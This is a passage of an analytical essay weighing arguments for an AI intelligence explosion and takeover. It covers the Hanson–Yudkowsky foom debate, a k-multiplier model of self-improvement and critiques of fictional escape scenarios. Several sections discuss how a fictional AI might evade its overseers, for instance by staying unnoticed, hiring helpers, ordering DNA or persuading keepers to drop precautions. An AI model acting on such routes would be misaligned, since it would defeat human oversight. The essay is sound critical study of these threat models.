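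The culture objection also offers only limited reassurance about AI, because an AI can read our libraries instead of waiting 190,000 years for its own. Barak doubts that it helps much to think of algorithms as a new species, but he accepts that a simulated population of average humans, larger and faster than the real one, would speed up scientific discovery. If human power comes from many minds pooling what they learn, then a hundred thousand copies of an AI that share their memories look like a better culture than ours.

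Chollet needs Kelly's premise as well as his own to resist this. Reading the library can teach an AI what civilisation already knows, but to pull far ahead it has to add new knowledge. How fast it can do that depends on whether knowledge accumulates at the speed of thought or at the speed of experiments. In Go the two speeds were the same, because a program could experiment by playing against itself, and three days were enough. The people of 1517 needed to learn how gases behave, which they could not have done without physical experiments.

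## Hanson against Yudkowsky: whether "intelligence" is one thing that can feed on itself

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University who previously spent nine years as an AI researcher, grants believers in superintelligence more than Chollet or Kelly does. He expects machines eventually to beat people at nearly all mental tasks, and he thinks the world economy could then grow much faster than it does today. He rejects only the idea of a local explosion, in which one small project far outpaces everyone else. He and Yudkowsky argued about this for weeks in late 2008 on Overcoming Bias, a blog they then shared. They debated again in person in 2011, and MIRI collected the exchange in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). "Foom" is Yudkowsky's word for an intelligence explosion.

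At the 2011 debate, an audience member asked whether an object the size of the room, brought back from a thousand years in the future, could take over the world. Hanson said he had no doubt that it could. Yudkowsky held up a phone and asked whether something that size could do it, and Hanson said "Probably". A fellow economist, writing for Econlib (2013), agreed with Hanson that any superintelligence would arrive gradually and in many places. But he was surprised that Hanson found superintelligence plausible, because he saw no clear tendency for clever creatures to make themselves cleverer.

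Hanson argues against a particular story about AI. In it, a small team with a tiny share of the world's resources finds a big improvement to its AI's design. The improved AI helps the team find several more, while rival projects hardly advance. Within hours or months, the AI is better than the rest of the world put together at innovating, or at stealing. Muehlhauser (2016) quotes one of Hanson's descriptions of this story in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*, and *Our Future*, a collection of Hanson's posts on Arjun Panickssery's website, includes a longer one from 2017. Hanson points out that someone can reject this story and still believe that machines will be far smarter than us, that this will happen soon, and that growth will speed up enormously.

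According to Kaj Sotala's summary for the book, Hanson put the chance of such a sudden rise at under 1% and Yudkowsky at over 10%. Hanson still told Yudkowsky that somebody should be working on the danger, but he objected to how much attention it took from other futures.

### A theory of betterness

Hanson came closest to making the charge of begging the question in "The Betterness Explosion", a June 2011 post. He asks us to imagine someone discovering the beginnings of a grand theory of betterness. The discoverer uses it to become healthier, richer and better organized, and also to improve the theory itself. After a few rounds, the discoverer can run a business, win an election or raise an army better than anyone else, and soon owns or rules the world.

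Hanson thinks that "intelligence", as people use it in these scenarios, "pretty much just means 'betterness'", or at least mental betterness. "Better" is a word for whatever we want from a thing, and there is no reason to expect one theory to cover it, so nobody worries about betterness feeding on itself. When we call a person, a company or a machine intelligent, we mean that it has many useful abilities. Making it more intelligent means improving many of them, which is slow. He allows an exception for removing a handicap. If a drug has left someone hardly able to think, getting rid of the drug improves nearly all their abilities at once.

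The objection is easiest to assess if we write out the loop that is supposed to produce the explosion:

1. When an AI improves a part of itself, it becomes more intelligent.
2. A more intelligent AI is better at improving itself.

The loop seems inevitable only if "intelligent" changes meaning between the two steps. If it means good at mental tasks in general, step 2 is true by definition, since improving an AI is a mental task, but step 1 is doubtful. An AI that finds a better way to store memories gets better at whatever depends on memory, which may or may not include inventing the next improvement. If "intelligent" means good at whatever has just improved, step 1 is true by definition, but step 2 is doubtful.

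That is a good objection to the bare argument, but it does not show that the loop fails. A good cup of tea and a good haircut have nothing in common except that we like them, whereas mental tasks might share some machinery. People who do well on one kind of mental test do tend to do well on others. Hanson's answer is that a brain is a collection of modules and most tasks use many of them, so scores would correlate even if each module varied independently. If there were a hundred equally important modules and each task drew on fifty at random, any two tasks would share about 25. That is enough for a correlation of about 0.5, although no single module affects every task. The test scores are therefore consistent with both views.

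Speed is a better counterexample. In 2011 Yudkowsky compared a laptop running at two billion cycles a second with a brain whose cells fire about two hundred times a second. A machine that did what a brain does, only a million times faster, would fit a year of thinking into 31 seconds. Speed is one property, an engineer can measure it without knowing anyone's goals, and it would help with nearly every mental task. Hanson replied that lots of people have such machines in their basements. His reply shifts the argument from the meaning of "intelligence" to who has access to the machines. Even if something general improves every ability together, one project could take over only if the others couldn't buy the same improvement.

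### UberTool and the computer mouse

Hanson opened the 2008 debate by imagining a company, UberTool, that has found a set of tools useful for improving one another. It wants millions of dollars to put them through repeated rounds of mutual improvement, and it plans to keep the best versions to itself until its costs are low enough for it to suddenly dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would persuade an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working. Tools have always helped people make better tools, but he counts only three bursts of mutual improvement that suddenly and lastingly raised the growth rate of the whole world: the arrivals of humans, farming and industry.

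He then named Douglas Engelbart, a computer pioneer who had come close to trying it. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to make people better at solving problems, including the problem of building better computer tools. His team built a working system, and in 1968 he showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Although he was decades ahead of most of his field, he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. Hanson doubts that even seeing modern software would have helped Engelbart much, because useful tools depend on thousands of small insights, which come from a large community of builders and users. He asked why, if UberTool's plan is unreasonable, we should believe the same plan when the tool is an AI.

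Hanson and Yudkowsky agree that Engelbart never had a chance of taking over the world. Yudkowsky argues that Engelbart's tools improved too small a part of the work. A word processor makes it easier to move sentences around, but most of the effort of writing goes into thinking of them, which happens in parts of the brain that the tools don't affect. An expected gain of 20% might really be 2%. Engelbart's team also got nearly all its technology from outside. Yudkowsky points out that if a group creates only 1% of the progress it uses, a 50% improvement in its own work speeds up overall progress by only 0.5%.

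Improving one part improves the whole in proportion to that part's share of performance. A 50% gain in a part that accounts for 5% of performance improves the whole by 2.5%. If the part accounts for half of performance, the same gain improves the whole by 25%. Yudkowsky claims that with AI, the part open to improvement would be the thinking itself, which he believes has by far the largest share. He joked that we might have had a problem if every click of the mouse had raised Engelbart's IQ by one point.

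Hanson asked whether Yudkowsky really thought that an office worker with modern computers was only 10% more productive than one in 1950. Yudkowsky replied that most of the extra output doesn't go into making better computers, and that only gains people can reinvest this way count.

If Engelbart failed because nobody had improved the brains on his team, an AI that can improve its own thinking does not have that problem. But if he failed because good tools need the experience of thousands of users, a brilliant AI in a basement still lacks those users. An AI running as many thousands of copies could supply a community of builders, but it would have more trouble supplying customers who use its products for real work and complain when they fail.

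### Cities and blacksmiths

Hanson often compares minds to cities. In a 2010 post in *Our Future*, he notes that the land around New York was worth an estimated $28 trillion in 2006, mainly because of how people had organized themselves on it. Nobody really understands why the arrangement works so well. Even so, we don't expect a deep theory of cities to let its discoverer build a far better one in the desert, sell the land for trillions and spend the proceeds on conquest. Cities work well because a great many details are right, and Hanson thinks the same is true of minds.

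In 2014 he applied this to *Superintelligence*, a book in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that the first project to build a machine smarter than humans may well end up ruling the world. Hanson asks how one project could innovate faster than everyone else combined, when everyone else is also trying as hard as they can. If better software makes it easier to write more software, it does so outside the project as well as inside. A project that hides its discoveries stops rivals from copying them, but gives up the money it could earn by selling them. Someone in the year 1000 who heard that "industry" was coming, and that it involved iron and coal, might have imagined a blacksmith forging an industry by himself and using it to make everyone obey him. Real industry took thousands of inventions in thousands of places, and Hanson expects the same of superintelligence.

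The blacksmith joke assumes that intelligence resembles industry, just as Yudkowsky's stories assume that it resembles a weapon. The important question is how many separate discoveries a powerful mind requires. In 2011 Yudkowsky guessed that about ten more insights, each as deep as the modern mathematical theory of cause and effect, would be enough to build one. He reached this number by looking through an encyclopedia of cognitive science and judging how much of it researchers already understood. Hanson thought most of a mind's power comes from its content, the huge stock of facts, routines and strategies it holds. He cited Douglas Lenat, who built Eurisko, a 1980s program that could rewrite its own rules of thumb. Eurisko won a championship in a war game called Traveller and then ran out of useful changes to make. Lenat concluded that a program has to know a great deal before it can learn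 quickly. Yudkowsky admired Eurisko as perhaps the most sophisticated self-improving AI built up to then, but blamed its failure on a lack of insight.

Yudkowsky also gave reasons to expect one project to pull ahead. AI researchers in 2008 mostly wrote their own programs from scratch, and nobody could buy learned concepts and use them in a system of a different design. If AIs can't trade what they learn, each has to work things out for itself, and the leader's advances don't spread to its rivals. He expected one of them to cross a threshold, as our ancestors did when they surpassed chimpanzees.

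Hanson accepts that a threshold could produce a sudden lead. His example is whole-brain emulation, in which engineers scan a human brain and run a model of it on a computer. The emulation is useless until the model is right, and then it can do whatever the person could. If computers were already cheap when the first emulation worked, its owners could quickly run many copies, though Hanson thought computers would probably still be expensive then. He wants a reason to think that ordinary AI software has such a threshold. The main case offered is human evolution, which is a single example with a very different kind of designer.

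### A growth model with a fixed brain

Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed partly about which evidence to use. Hanson wanted to rely on concepts that had already proved useful to a community of researchers, and he thought economics had the best ones for broad growth in abilities. Dozens of causes of growth have come and gone over the last few million years, but the rate has jumped only three times, with the arrival of humans, farming and industry. The gains from farming and industry were also spread more evenly than those from the arrival of humans, which Hanson attributed mainly to information leaking more easily between competitors. An AI's ability to redesign itself would be another new cause of growth, and most new causes don't produce a jump.

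Yudkowsky answered, wrongly, that economists treat discoveries as something that "black-box engineers and scientists" hand to the economy from outside. He withdrew the remark after Hanson and a commenter pointed him to a large literature on "endogenous growth", whose models explain how an economy produces its own innovations. A narrower version of his point still holds, because the brains making the discoveries have stayed roughly the same throughout the history these models describe. The models can include more researchers or better-equipped ones, but the data contain no case in which research produced a better brain for doing research.

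Yudkowsky illustrated the difference with Moore's law, the observation that computing power doubles about every 18 months. Chip designers already use computers, so one could say that the process feeds on itself. He proposed giving Intel's engineers computers from ten years in the future, with the technology sealed inside, and seeing how much faster they worked. He guessed that the doubling time would fall from 18 months to about 17. If the engineers themselves ran as software on the chips they design, and their tools sped up to match, the first doubling would still take 18 months. The engineers would then think twice as fast, so the next doubling would take nine months and the one after that four and a half. The infinite series of doublings would take 36 months in total.

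In symbols, let y be the number of years of thinking the engineers have done, and let computer speed grow as eʸ. For human engineers, y simply increases with the calendar. For engineers who run on their own chips, thinking time passes at the speed of the chips, so

dy/dt = eʸ, which gives y = −ln(C − t).

This expression becomes infinite at t = C. Yudkowsky says this won't happen, because physics limits how fast a computer can be. He offers the example to show that a trend produced by unchanging researchers can't simply continue once the researchers improve along with their product. Hanson replied that the model leaves out the usual elements of even the simplest growth models, and that many positive feedback loops never produce accelerating growth. Hanson is right on both points. The calculation shows that feedback can change a trend completely, but its conclusion depends on the assumption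 that everything the engineers need speeds up with them.

### When gains keep producing gains

Yudkowsky's clearest example of a loop that fails is an optimizing compiler, a program that rewrites other programs to make them run faster. Suppose it can make itself 20% faster, and that the extra speed gives it time to find a few more improvements. It is 24% faster than at the start after the second round and 24.8% faster after the third, and it never gets past 25%.

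The general rule is short. Let k be the number of further gains that each gain produces. One initial gain leads to k more, those lead to k², and so on, and the total is

1 + k + k² + k³ + … = 1/(1 − k)

as long as k is below 1. The compiler has k = 0.2, so its first gain of 20% becomes 20% × 1.25, or 25%. If k is 1 or more, the sum has no limit.

| k | Total gain for each initial gain |
|---|---|
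| 0.2 | 1.25 |
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 100 |
| 1 or more | No limit |

Yudkowsky took the letter k from nuclear physics, where it stands for the average number of neutrons from one splitting atom that go on to split another. In December 1942 Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago built a pile of uranium and graphite that reached k = 1.0006 with its 57th layer. Fermi let it run for 28 minutes, and the neutron count doubled every two minutes, growing about 16,000-fold. If k had been 0.9994, the reaction would have levelled off. Yudkowsky argued that a self-improving AI is similarly likely to "flatline or FOOM", because only a very particular pattern of diminishing returns would keep it improving at a pace humans could follow.

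The formula doesn't fully support Yudkowsky. The difference between a k just under 1 and a k just over 1 becomes dramatic only after an enormous number of rounds, which a pile goes through in a short time. After 50 rounds, one gain has grown to about 40 if k is 0.99 and about 64 if k is 1.01. If each round means training a new AI for six months, those 50 rounds take 25 years. And while people keep adding improvements of their own, a k below 1 multiplies their work. The multiplier rises smoothly from 2 to 10 as k rises from 0.5 to 0.9. To get an explosion within weeks, Yudkowsky needs both a k above 1 and very short rounds.

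The same rule can express Hanson's objection. If every gain in AI produces three further gains across the whole world, k for the world is 3. A project that makes 1% of the world's discoveries and can use only its own has a k of about 0.03, so progress would explode worldwide but not within the project. For a local explosion, the project would have to produce more than a third of the world's relevant progress, or make discoveries that are far more useful to it than to anybody else. Yudkowsky accepts this logic. He wrote that a concentrated foom has to "swallow" as many as possible of the processes that drive it, and he expects a sufficiently capable AI to do this by taking over the work of designing AI from the humans outside.

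### Do improvements get harder to find?

k need not stay the same from one round to the next. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky makes the returns on reinvested thinking the central question and looks for evidence in evolution, computer chess and the history of technology. In *New report*, the post announcing the paper, he expands on his argument from our ancestors' growing brains, adding that better wiring presumably made extra brain tissue more valuable.

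Yudkowsky also argues in the debate that natural selection did not slow down on the way to humans. *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long to evolve from *Homo erectus* as *Homo erectus* did from *Homo habilis*. A human brain is only about three times as large as we would expect in a primate of our size, so the improvement did not need a hundredfold increase in brain size either. If blind trial and error met no barrier before reaching us, Yudkowsky sees no reason to expect one exactly at the human level. This is decent evidence that better minds than ours are possible. It is weaker evidence about k because, as Yudkowsky acknowledges, evolution was not a loop of this kind, and smarter apes did not improve natural selection itself.

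He adds that k can rise without any clever discovery. Suppose a slowly self-improving AI gets ten thousand times as much computing power, by renting it or breaking into other people's machines. It might work on its own design only ten times as fast, but every later improvement to its code would run on all the new hardware and so produce more gains than before. Similarly, adding uranium to a pile raises k even though the atoms behave as they did before.

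The philosopher David Thorstad argues the opposite in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024). He thinks that claims of explosive growth need unusually strong evidence and that their defenders have not supplied it. Good ideas usually become harder to find as a field uses up the easy ones. A process with many parts slows to the pace of the part that improves least. Physical limits eventually stop any exponential trend. Adding computing power tends to improve performance less and less. If he is right, k may start above 1 and soon fall below it.

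Thorstad's best-known figure comes from economists who studied Moore's law. Keeping chips on their usual doubling schedule now takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s, so each researcher achieves far less. But over the same four decades or so, chips doubled in density about twenty times, making them roughly a million times denser. If the researchers had been programs whose speed rose with the density of their own chips, research effort would have grown a million-fold when only an 18-fold increase was needed. Progress would have accelerated enormously, even though the problems were getting harder. The figure therefore shows that ideas get harder to find, but not that they get harder fast enough to keep k below 1. To argue that k would stay below 1 in this case, Thorstad needs his point about slow parts, since chip designers also depend on factories and test runs,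 which would not have sped up a million times.

Thorstad also uses studies of tasks such as chess and weather forecasting, in which computing power had to grow exponentially to produce steady gains. The choice of scale matters here, as it did when Hutter asked how to score a chess program. Every 400 points of chess rating multiplies the odds of winning by ten, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds. Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that chess programs need so much more computing power for each gain because they search moves by brute force, whereas a human player who studies for longer learns patterns and seems to improve at a steady rate. An AI somewhere between the two would get more from its hardware than a chess program does, but he had no measurement to show where it would fall.

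### What automated research would do to k

In 2008 nobody could measure k, since no AI did much AI research. An invented example shows how k would depend on the share of research that AI takes over. Suppose a company's AI agents finish a quarter of its research work instantly and without help. People do the other 75%, so research goes 1.33 times as fast as it would without the agents. If progress is otherwise steady, that speed corresponds to k = 0.25. If the agents finish half of the work, research goes twice as fast and k is 0.5.

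A company that estimated k from its agents' success rate on short tasks could easily overestimate it, because longer tasks are usually harder, researchers choose which jobs to hand over, and somebody has to check the results. The company could also underestimate k, since agents can run experiments that no one would have paid a person to do.

Raising the automated share of the work from a quarter to half increases the multiplier by only 50%, from 1.33 to 2, while raising it from half to 95% increases it tenfold, from 2 to 20. Most of the effect of automating research therefore comes near the end, and its timing depends on the jobs that agents do worst. A company whose agents handled everything except one kind of programming would still have to wait for people to do that programming. Agents like these would help Yudkowsky's case, because they would do part of the thinking that Engelbart's tools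 could not do. But a local explosion depends on a company's lead over its competitors, which k does not measure.

An agent can also be good at carrying out a researcher's plan but poor at thinking of one. k depends most on the step in which an AI finds a new idea that makes the next AI better. Researchers could test this step directly by asking an AI to invent a training method as good as one that people recently devised and the AI has never seen.

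A low score would suggest a low k, but the comparison would put the AI at a disadvantage because it would have a limited budget, while the human method would be one that had worked out of all the ideas people had tried. Achieving a tenth of the gain from a good human discovery might still be worthwhile if a hundred low-budget attempts each found a different improvement and the improvements worked together. Repeated attempts would add nothing if they all found the same improvement.

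## The defence that stories only show what is possible

Chollet, Kelly and Hanson all doubt that extra thinking gives as much power as it does in the stories. A defender can reply that the stories are meant to show only that an outcome could happen, so a critic who asks whether it is likely has missed the point. The strength of this possibility defence depends on what the storyteller is using the story for.

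### One case against "never"

A single exception is enough to refute a claim that something can never happen. Suppose a sceptic claims that a program without hands cannot affect the physical world, and that people who hold the power switch cannot lose control. A storyteller can answer by describing one course of events in which these claims are false, without estimating any probabilities. This works best if the sceptic already accepts every step. Laboratories make DNA to order, people take jobs from employers they have never met, and people rarely switch off a machine that seems to be behaving well. A sceptic who grants all this has to give up both claims or explain why the steps could not happen together.

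Yudkowsky draws a moral of this kind from *That Alien Message*. People occasionally tell him that there is a theoretical limit to what anyone can deduce from a finite amount of data. He agrees, but objects when they assume that the limit must be close to what they are used to. He points out that a supernova's power is also limited, but a flame-retardant jumpsuit would not protect anyone from it. The story ends with the aliens' own thinkers repeating that there is a bound on what anyone can learn from the senses, without seeing what it means for them.

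The logic is correct, since a limit can exist and still be far above us, but we can't tell from the story whether it is far above us or just above us. Yudkowsky is more careful here than his critics usually allow. He would like to say that no mind will ever come close to using its evidence efficiently, but he doesn't trust himself to set limits on a superintelligence. He would bet on the claim, though not at very extreme odds.

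### How large a gap the stories need

Defenders also argue that the stories need only a large but finite gap between the AI and its overseers. In a review of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, the computer scientist Ernest Davis attributed to Bostrom the views that intelligence is potentially infinite and that an AI could achieve "virtual omnipotence". MIRI's *Davis on AI capability and motivation* replies that Bostrom holds neither view. Humans have a decisive advantage over chimpanzees even though there is much that humans cannot do, and an AI would need only the same kind of advantage over us.

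Suppose an escape plan has to finish within three days, and deliveries and chemical reactions take up two of them however clever the planner is. A mind that does its thinking in less than a day will succeed, and thinking even faster would not help. If those steps take four days instead, no speed of thought is enough. Extra thinking stops helping at some point in both cases, so the defence is right that critics cannot refute the stories just by showing that returns to cognition run out. They have to show that the returns run out too soon for the plan to work. But defenders who give up omnipotence must also say how big the gap between the AI and humans would be and why that is big enough.

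MIRI's answer relies on speed. It cites Bostrom's estimate that physics allows a mind at least a million times faster than a human brain. Davis had objected that running faster only saves time, and that a larger brain doesn't give elephants power over mice. MIRI replies that saving time is what worries Bostrom, and that a millionfold difference is far larger than any between elephants and mice. By its figures, AI scientists whose only advantage was speed could make 115 years of intellectual progress in an hour and 250,000 years' worth in three months. MIRI compares them to a person who travels a thousand years into the past with all 21st-century knowledge and technology.

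A million hours is about 115 years, but these are years of thinking, so Kelly's complaint about thinkism applies. Unlike the time traveller, the fast mind doesn't bring working machines or the results of a thousand years of experiments. MIRI concedes part of Kelly's point in a footnote, acknowledging that if a breakthrough requires a huge particle accelerator, getting the resources to build it may hold an AI back more than its thinking speed does.

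MIRI also says that the claim that more intelligence must bring correspondingly more power is too strong, or else trivial if "intelligence" just means a kind of power. It then recommends using the word to mean roughly the power that doesn't depend on an agent's physical strength or particular surroundings. Anyone may define the word this way, but doing so makes the first step of the argument, from a mental advantage to control of the world, true almost by definition.

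### What a consistent plot can hide

A story that never contradicts itself shows that its outcome is logically possible, but the outcome may still be physically impossible. H. G. Wells told a coherent story about a time machine, and nobody takes it as a reason to think that one would work.

In *That Alien Message*, every nanotechnological device in the humans' universe melts down, as does every powerful AI. In the aliens' universe, tiny machines assemble themselves from a few vials at the first attempt. Yudkowsky invented both sets of physical laws, so he could make the same technology impossible in one universe and easy in the other. Chemists would have to judge whether a designer who had never made such a machine could get one to work in our universe, and the plot would read just as smoothly if the answer were no.

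Yudkowsky's 2007 essay, *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, explains why readers tend to overlook this. He points out that a novelist has to pick one outcome, and adds that people treat a film as a historical case. They don't believe *The Terminator* is a prophecy, but when someone proposes building a very smart AI, they bring up the film's nuclear war as though it had happened on another planet.

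He also gives a rough measure of how much a plot takes for granted. He says that asking whether AIs will put us into capsules, as in *The Matrix*, means jumping to a "100-bit proposition", one as specific as a guess at a hundred coin tosses. It would take 98 bits of evidence to narrow the field to four equally likely possibilities, and only a few more to make one of them nearly certain. Almost all the evidence is therefore needed just to justify considering this scenario instead of countless others, and a film's audience considers it without that evidence. The same is true of a story about vials and a hired helper. It could happen, but so could a huge number of stories in which the vials never arrive.

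In 1983 the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman published evidence that a story can also make people's estimates of probability worse. They questioned 115 people, most of them professional analysts, at a forecasting conference in Istanbul in July 1982. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two countries would suspend relations. The second outcome cannot be likelier than the first, because it can only happen if the first does. Yet the second group's estimate was more than three times as high. Two other questions, one of them put to students at the University of British Columbia, gave smaller differences in the same direction.

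| Outcome in 1983 | Estimate for the outcome alone | Estimate with a cause added |
|---|---|---|
| The superpowers suspend relations (added cause: an invasion of Poland) | 0.14% | 0.47% |
| American oil consumption falls by 30% (added cause: a dramatic rise in prices) | 0.22% | 0.36% |
| A flood drowns over 1,000 people in North America (added cause: an earthquake in California) | 2.2% | 3.1% |

A plausible cause seems to do more than extra words to make a combination of events look likely. Of 115 students, 58% mistakenly thought a randomly chosen man was more likely to have had a heart attack and be over 55 than simply to have had a heart attack. When the question gave the heart attack to one man and the age to another, only 29% of a second group made the corresponding mistake. Stories about AI provide a cause for every event, so we should expect them to have the same effect, although we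 cannot tell from these experiments how large it would be.

Tversky and Kahneman accept the possibility defence. They say scenarios can usefully "establish the feasibility of outcomes" but become highly misleading when people use them as the main way to judge probability. They add that judging this way favours a plan's success, which is a chain of likely steps, over its failure, which can happen in many individually unlikely ways. If an escape needs five steps, each with an independent 90% chance of working, it succeeds only 59% of the time. A reader who found each step plausible may well be more confident than that. Yudkowsky knows about this danger and describes the Istanbul experiment in *Conjunction Fallacy*.

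### The dispute over Sable

Yudkowsky and Soares show the same awareness when they discuss Sable, the AI that destroys humanity in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The book's website says that each choice in a scenario may seem plausible on its own, but that it doesn't take many choices to make the whole path very unlikely. *Why did you pick this setup?*, a page on the site, says the story illustrates how the abstract arguments in the first part of the book fit together, and that those arguments "ultimately carry the case". Yudkowsky and Soares call the story "more plausible, and thus less realistic", because they expect the real future to be full of details that readers would find incredible. *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?* says they also kept Sable's rise slow, partly because a faster one would have felt less plausible.

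If the writers chose details partly because readers would find them believable, readers' belief in those details is no evidence that events would happen that way.

Yudkowsky and Soares claim more than possibility. They call the ending their "actual best guess according to what's physically possible", and argue that a destination can be predictable even when the path is not, because almost all paths lead to it. This is a reasonable kind of argument. Anyone can predict that Magnus Carlsen will beat a beginner without being able to predict his moves. But we can do that because Carlsen has a long record of winning, not because we can imagine many games in which he wins.

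Defenders of these stories suggest that ten or a hundred stories would be even more convincing than one. A route to power with five steps, each with an even chance of working, succeeds about 3% of the time. If an AI had twenty such routes and they were independent, at least one would work nearly half the time, so a collection of weak stories can add up to a strong case. But the routes may share a step. If every route requires the AI to stay unnoticed, and the chance of that is one in ten, no number of routes can raise the overall chance of success above one in ten. The AI may also get only one attempt, if a visible failure leads its overseers to shut it down. And if a hundred stories all rest on the assumption that a superintelligence can outmanoeuvre everybody else, they provide no more evidence for that assumption than one story does.

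Yudkowsky and Soares invite unpersuaded readers to write their own detailed story in which everything goes well. In their experience, such stories tend to make the AI either unrealistically powerless or unrealistically easy to align, meaning easy to give the goals we want. This exercise cannot settle the dispute about power, because a critic of the first step thinks a less powerful AI is realistic.

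*If the story started later, would the world be better prepared?* considers a world that has secured its computer networks and DNA laboratories. It answers that a rogue superintelligence would find another way, perhaps by starting a cult or buying robots to build a secret laboratory. Readers can examine those suggestions and ask how long they would take. But it considers it most likely that the AI would find a route we cannot anticipate, "because the AI is a superintelligence and we are not". That reply would work equally well against any obstacle. Here the defence comes closest to begging the question, since only someone who already expects very high returns to cognition would accept the reply.

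Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, the founders of the AI company Mechanize, object to the whole method in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. In the chapter that makes the book's main argument, that AIs will have the wrong goals, they count roughly 800 words of dialogue between fictional aliens, over 1,400 words about an invented company, and effectively no empirical research. This complaint is mostly about AIs' goals rather than their power. They also question the sharp line between an AI too weak to resist correction and one too strong to stop. They say Microsoft is somewhere in between, because nobody could easily shut it down and it could not easily take over the world. If AIs spend a long time in that middle range, people can observe problems and fix them.

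In a line-by-line reply on LessWrong, S.K. says that the first six chapters make the argument and the Sable chapters only explore how an AI might win. A reader of the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum adds that some dangers may not appear until AIs are very capable, so a purely logical argument can be a good reason for concern before there are any examples. That is true, and it answers the demand that every argument come with an experiment. But it doesn't establish the premise that a large mental advantage would overcome everything people could do in response, which is a claim about the world.

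Scott Alexander takes the danger seriously but shares some of the critics' frustration. In his review on Astral Codex Ten, he objects to Sable's "parallel scaling", which makes it much smarter when it runs on more chips at once. Alexander thinks this plot device turns a world of gradually improving, competing AIs into one where a single AI suddenly becomes dangerous. He says Yudkowsky and Soares should argue for parallel scaling if they believe in it, and if they don't, he wonders why they included it except to "rig the game in their favor". He prefers AI 2027, a scenario he worked on, in which people gradually give a misaligned AI control of the economy because it makes economic sense. That story relies much less on intelligence as a superpower, since the AI gets most of its power from people who want its services.

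The makers of the video version removed parallel scaling, and their Sable runs as many separate copies instead. AI in Context concludes that a dangerous scenario doesn't necessarily require major breakthroughs in design. The new version shows that a writer can tell the story without parallel scaling. But Sable still wins because the writers kept the ending, so the change is weak evidence about whether a real AI would win without it.

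The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* accepts the first step almost completely. The reviewer compares a superintelligence and its overseers to a parent and a group of five-year-olds. Children who try to trick their parents don't know what will give them away, such as superglue on the floor and on their hands. The reviewer thinks this gap is enough to defeat any plan the children could make, and that a superintelligence with long-term goals and no concern for us would probably kill us. The reviewer's doubts are about the second step, because companies may build AIs that are superhuman only in some respects, or that answer questions brilliantly without having goals. The reviewer concludes that the book proves "a fair bit less than what it states", and that its weakest claim is that a laboratory might accidentally build a superintelligence overnight.

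The comparison with parents mixes intelligence with other advantages. Parents recognise the superglue because they have decades of experience, and they also own the house, the phone and the money. A better test of what planning ability can do alone would give the children all of those and make the parent a newcomer locked in a bedroom.

### Changing the alien story

We can find out what a story takes for granted by changing one assumption at a time and checking whether the ending still follows. This shows which assumptions need evidence, though it tells us nothing directly about real AIs. The simplest assumption to change in *That Alien Message* is the speed ratio of about 60 billion to one. The table keeps the alien timetable fixed and gives the time the humans would have at each stage.

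| Stage | Alien time | Human time at 60 billion to one | At 1,000 to one | At 10 to one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the aliens explain how to reply | 9 minutes | 1 million years | 6 days | 1.4 hours |
| Studying the aliens and winning internet access | 30 minutes | 3.5 million years | 3 weeks | 5 hours |
| Learning the network's protocols | 5 minutes | 580,000 years | 3.5 days | 50 minutes |
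| The whole escape | 3 days | 500 million years | 8 years | 30 days |

At 1,000 to one, the humans can still think for half an hour whenever an alien pauses for two seconds. Their century of work on protein folding takes 37 alien days, so a tiny crew would miss the three-day schedule. But even if the twenty extra Einsteins of an earlier generation joined the crew of nine for the whole century, the work would total only 2,900 person-years. About 350 people could do it in eight years, or roughly three alien days, provided the work can be divided among them, and the planet has billions of people to choose from.

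The beginning is a harder problem, because the humans would have six days, instead of a million years, to realise that the aliens are slow and get everyone to agree to act stupid. They could stall, since a month of silence would last only 43 minutes for the aliens. The story would probably still end the same way, but on a longer schedule and with most of humanity awake.

At a speed ratio of 10 to one, the three-day ending fails because the humans would have only 30 days. Doing 2,900 person-years of work in that time would take about 35,000 people, and few research problems can be split up that finely. The original crew would need ten alien years. The humans are still cleverer than the aliens and might eventually win, but only by keeping a secret from their keepers for years. The story would then be about a long conspiracy whose outcome depended on discipline and luck at least as much as on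 speed.

If the humans had their full speed back but no laboratories filled orders, they would know exactly which molecules they wanted and have no way to make them. They might use their stolen money and hired alien to get a laboratory built, but that would presumably take the aliens months. Their speed would then be a handicap, because the Sun will probably make Earth too hot for life in about a billion years, which is only six alien days. At 1,000 to one, they could wait out a year-long building project in a thousand years. An AI could avoid this problem by pausing itself, but it would still have to wait for the builders, and its overseers would have all that time to notice.

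Suspicious overseers would weaken the story's case further. If the aliens stop the simulation after every message and spend a week studying the message, the humans get no thinking time during the pause, so the speed ratio no longer helps them, whether it is 60 billion or 10. They could still win if they were persuasive enough to talk a wary alien out of its precautions. Yudkowsky asserts that persuading the aliens is not difficult, because they aren't very bright, but the story contains no evidence about how well persuasion works on someone who expects a trick.

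Assuming that real overseers will be this careful would be equally arbitrary. The reviewer in The Argument points out that people already copy large amounts of AI output and run it unsupervised on their own computers, and doubts that anyone would follow a perfect containment plan even if experts designed one. Pausing after every message would also make a commercial AI nearly useless. Still, a story that depends on the overseers' carelessness shows less about the power of intelligence.

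A 60-million-fold cut in speed would therefore damage the plot less than removing the laboratories or having the keeper use the pause button. Yudkowsky could write a new route around either obstacle, but each route would rest on new assumptions that also need support.

### Three uses, three verdicts

A story can legitimately refute a claim that something is impossible. *That Alien Message* refutes the claim that a mind must be harmless because there is a limit to what it can learn, and the claim that a trapped mind has no conceivable way to act on the outside world. The story is not enough if the sceptic's claim is about physics, for instance that nobody could design self-assembling machines without years of trial and error. The defender then needs outside evidence that each doubtful step is physically possible, though not that it is likely.

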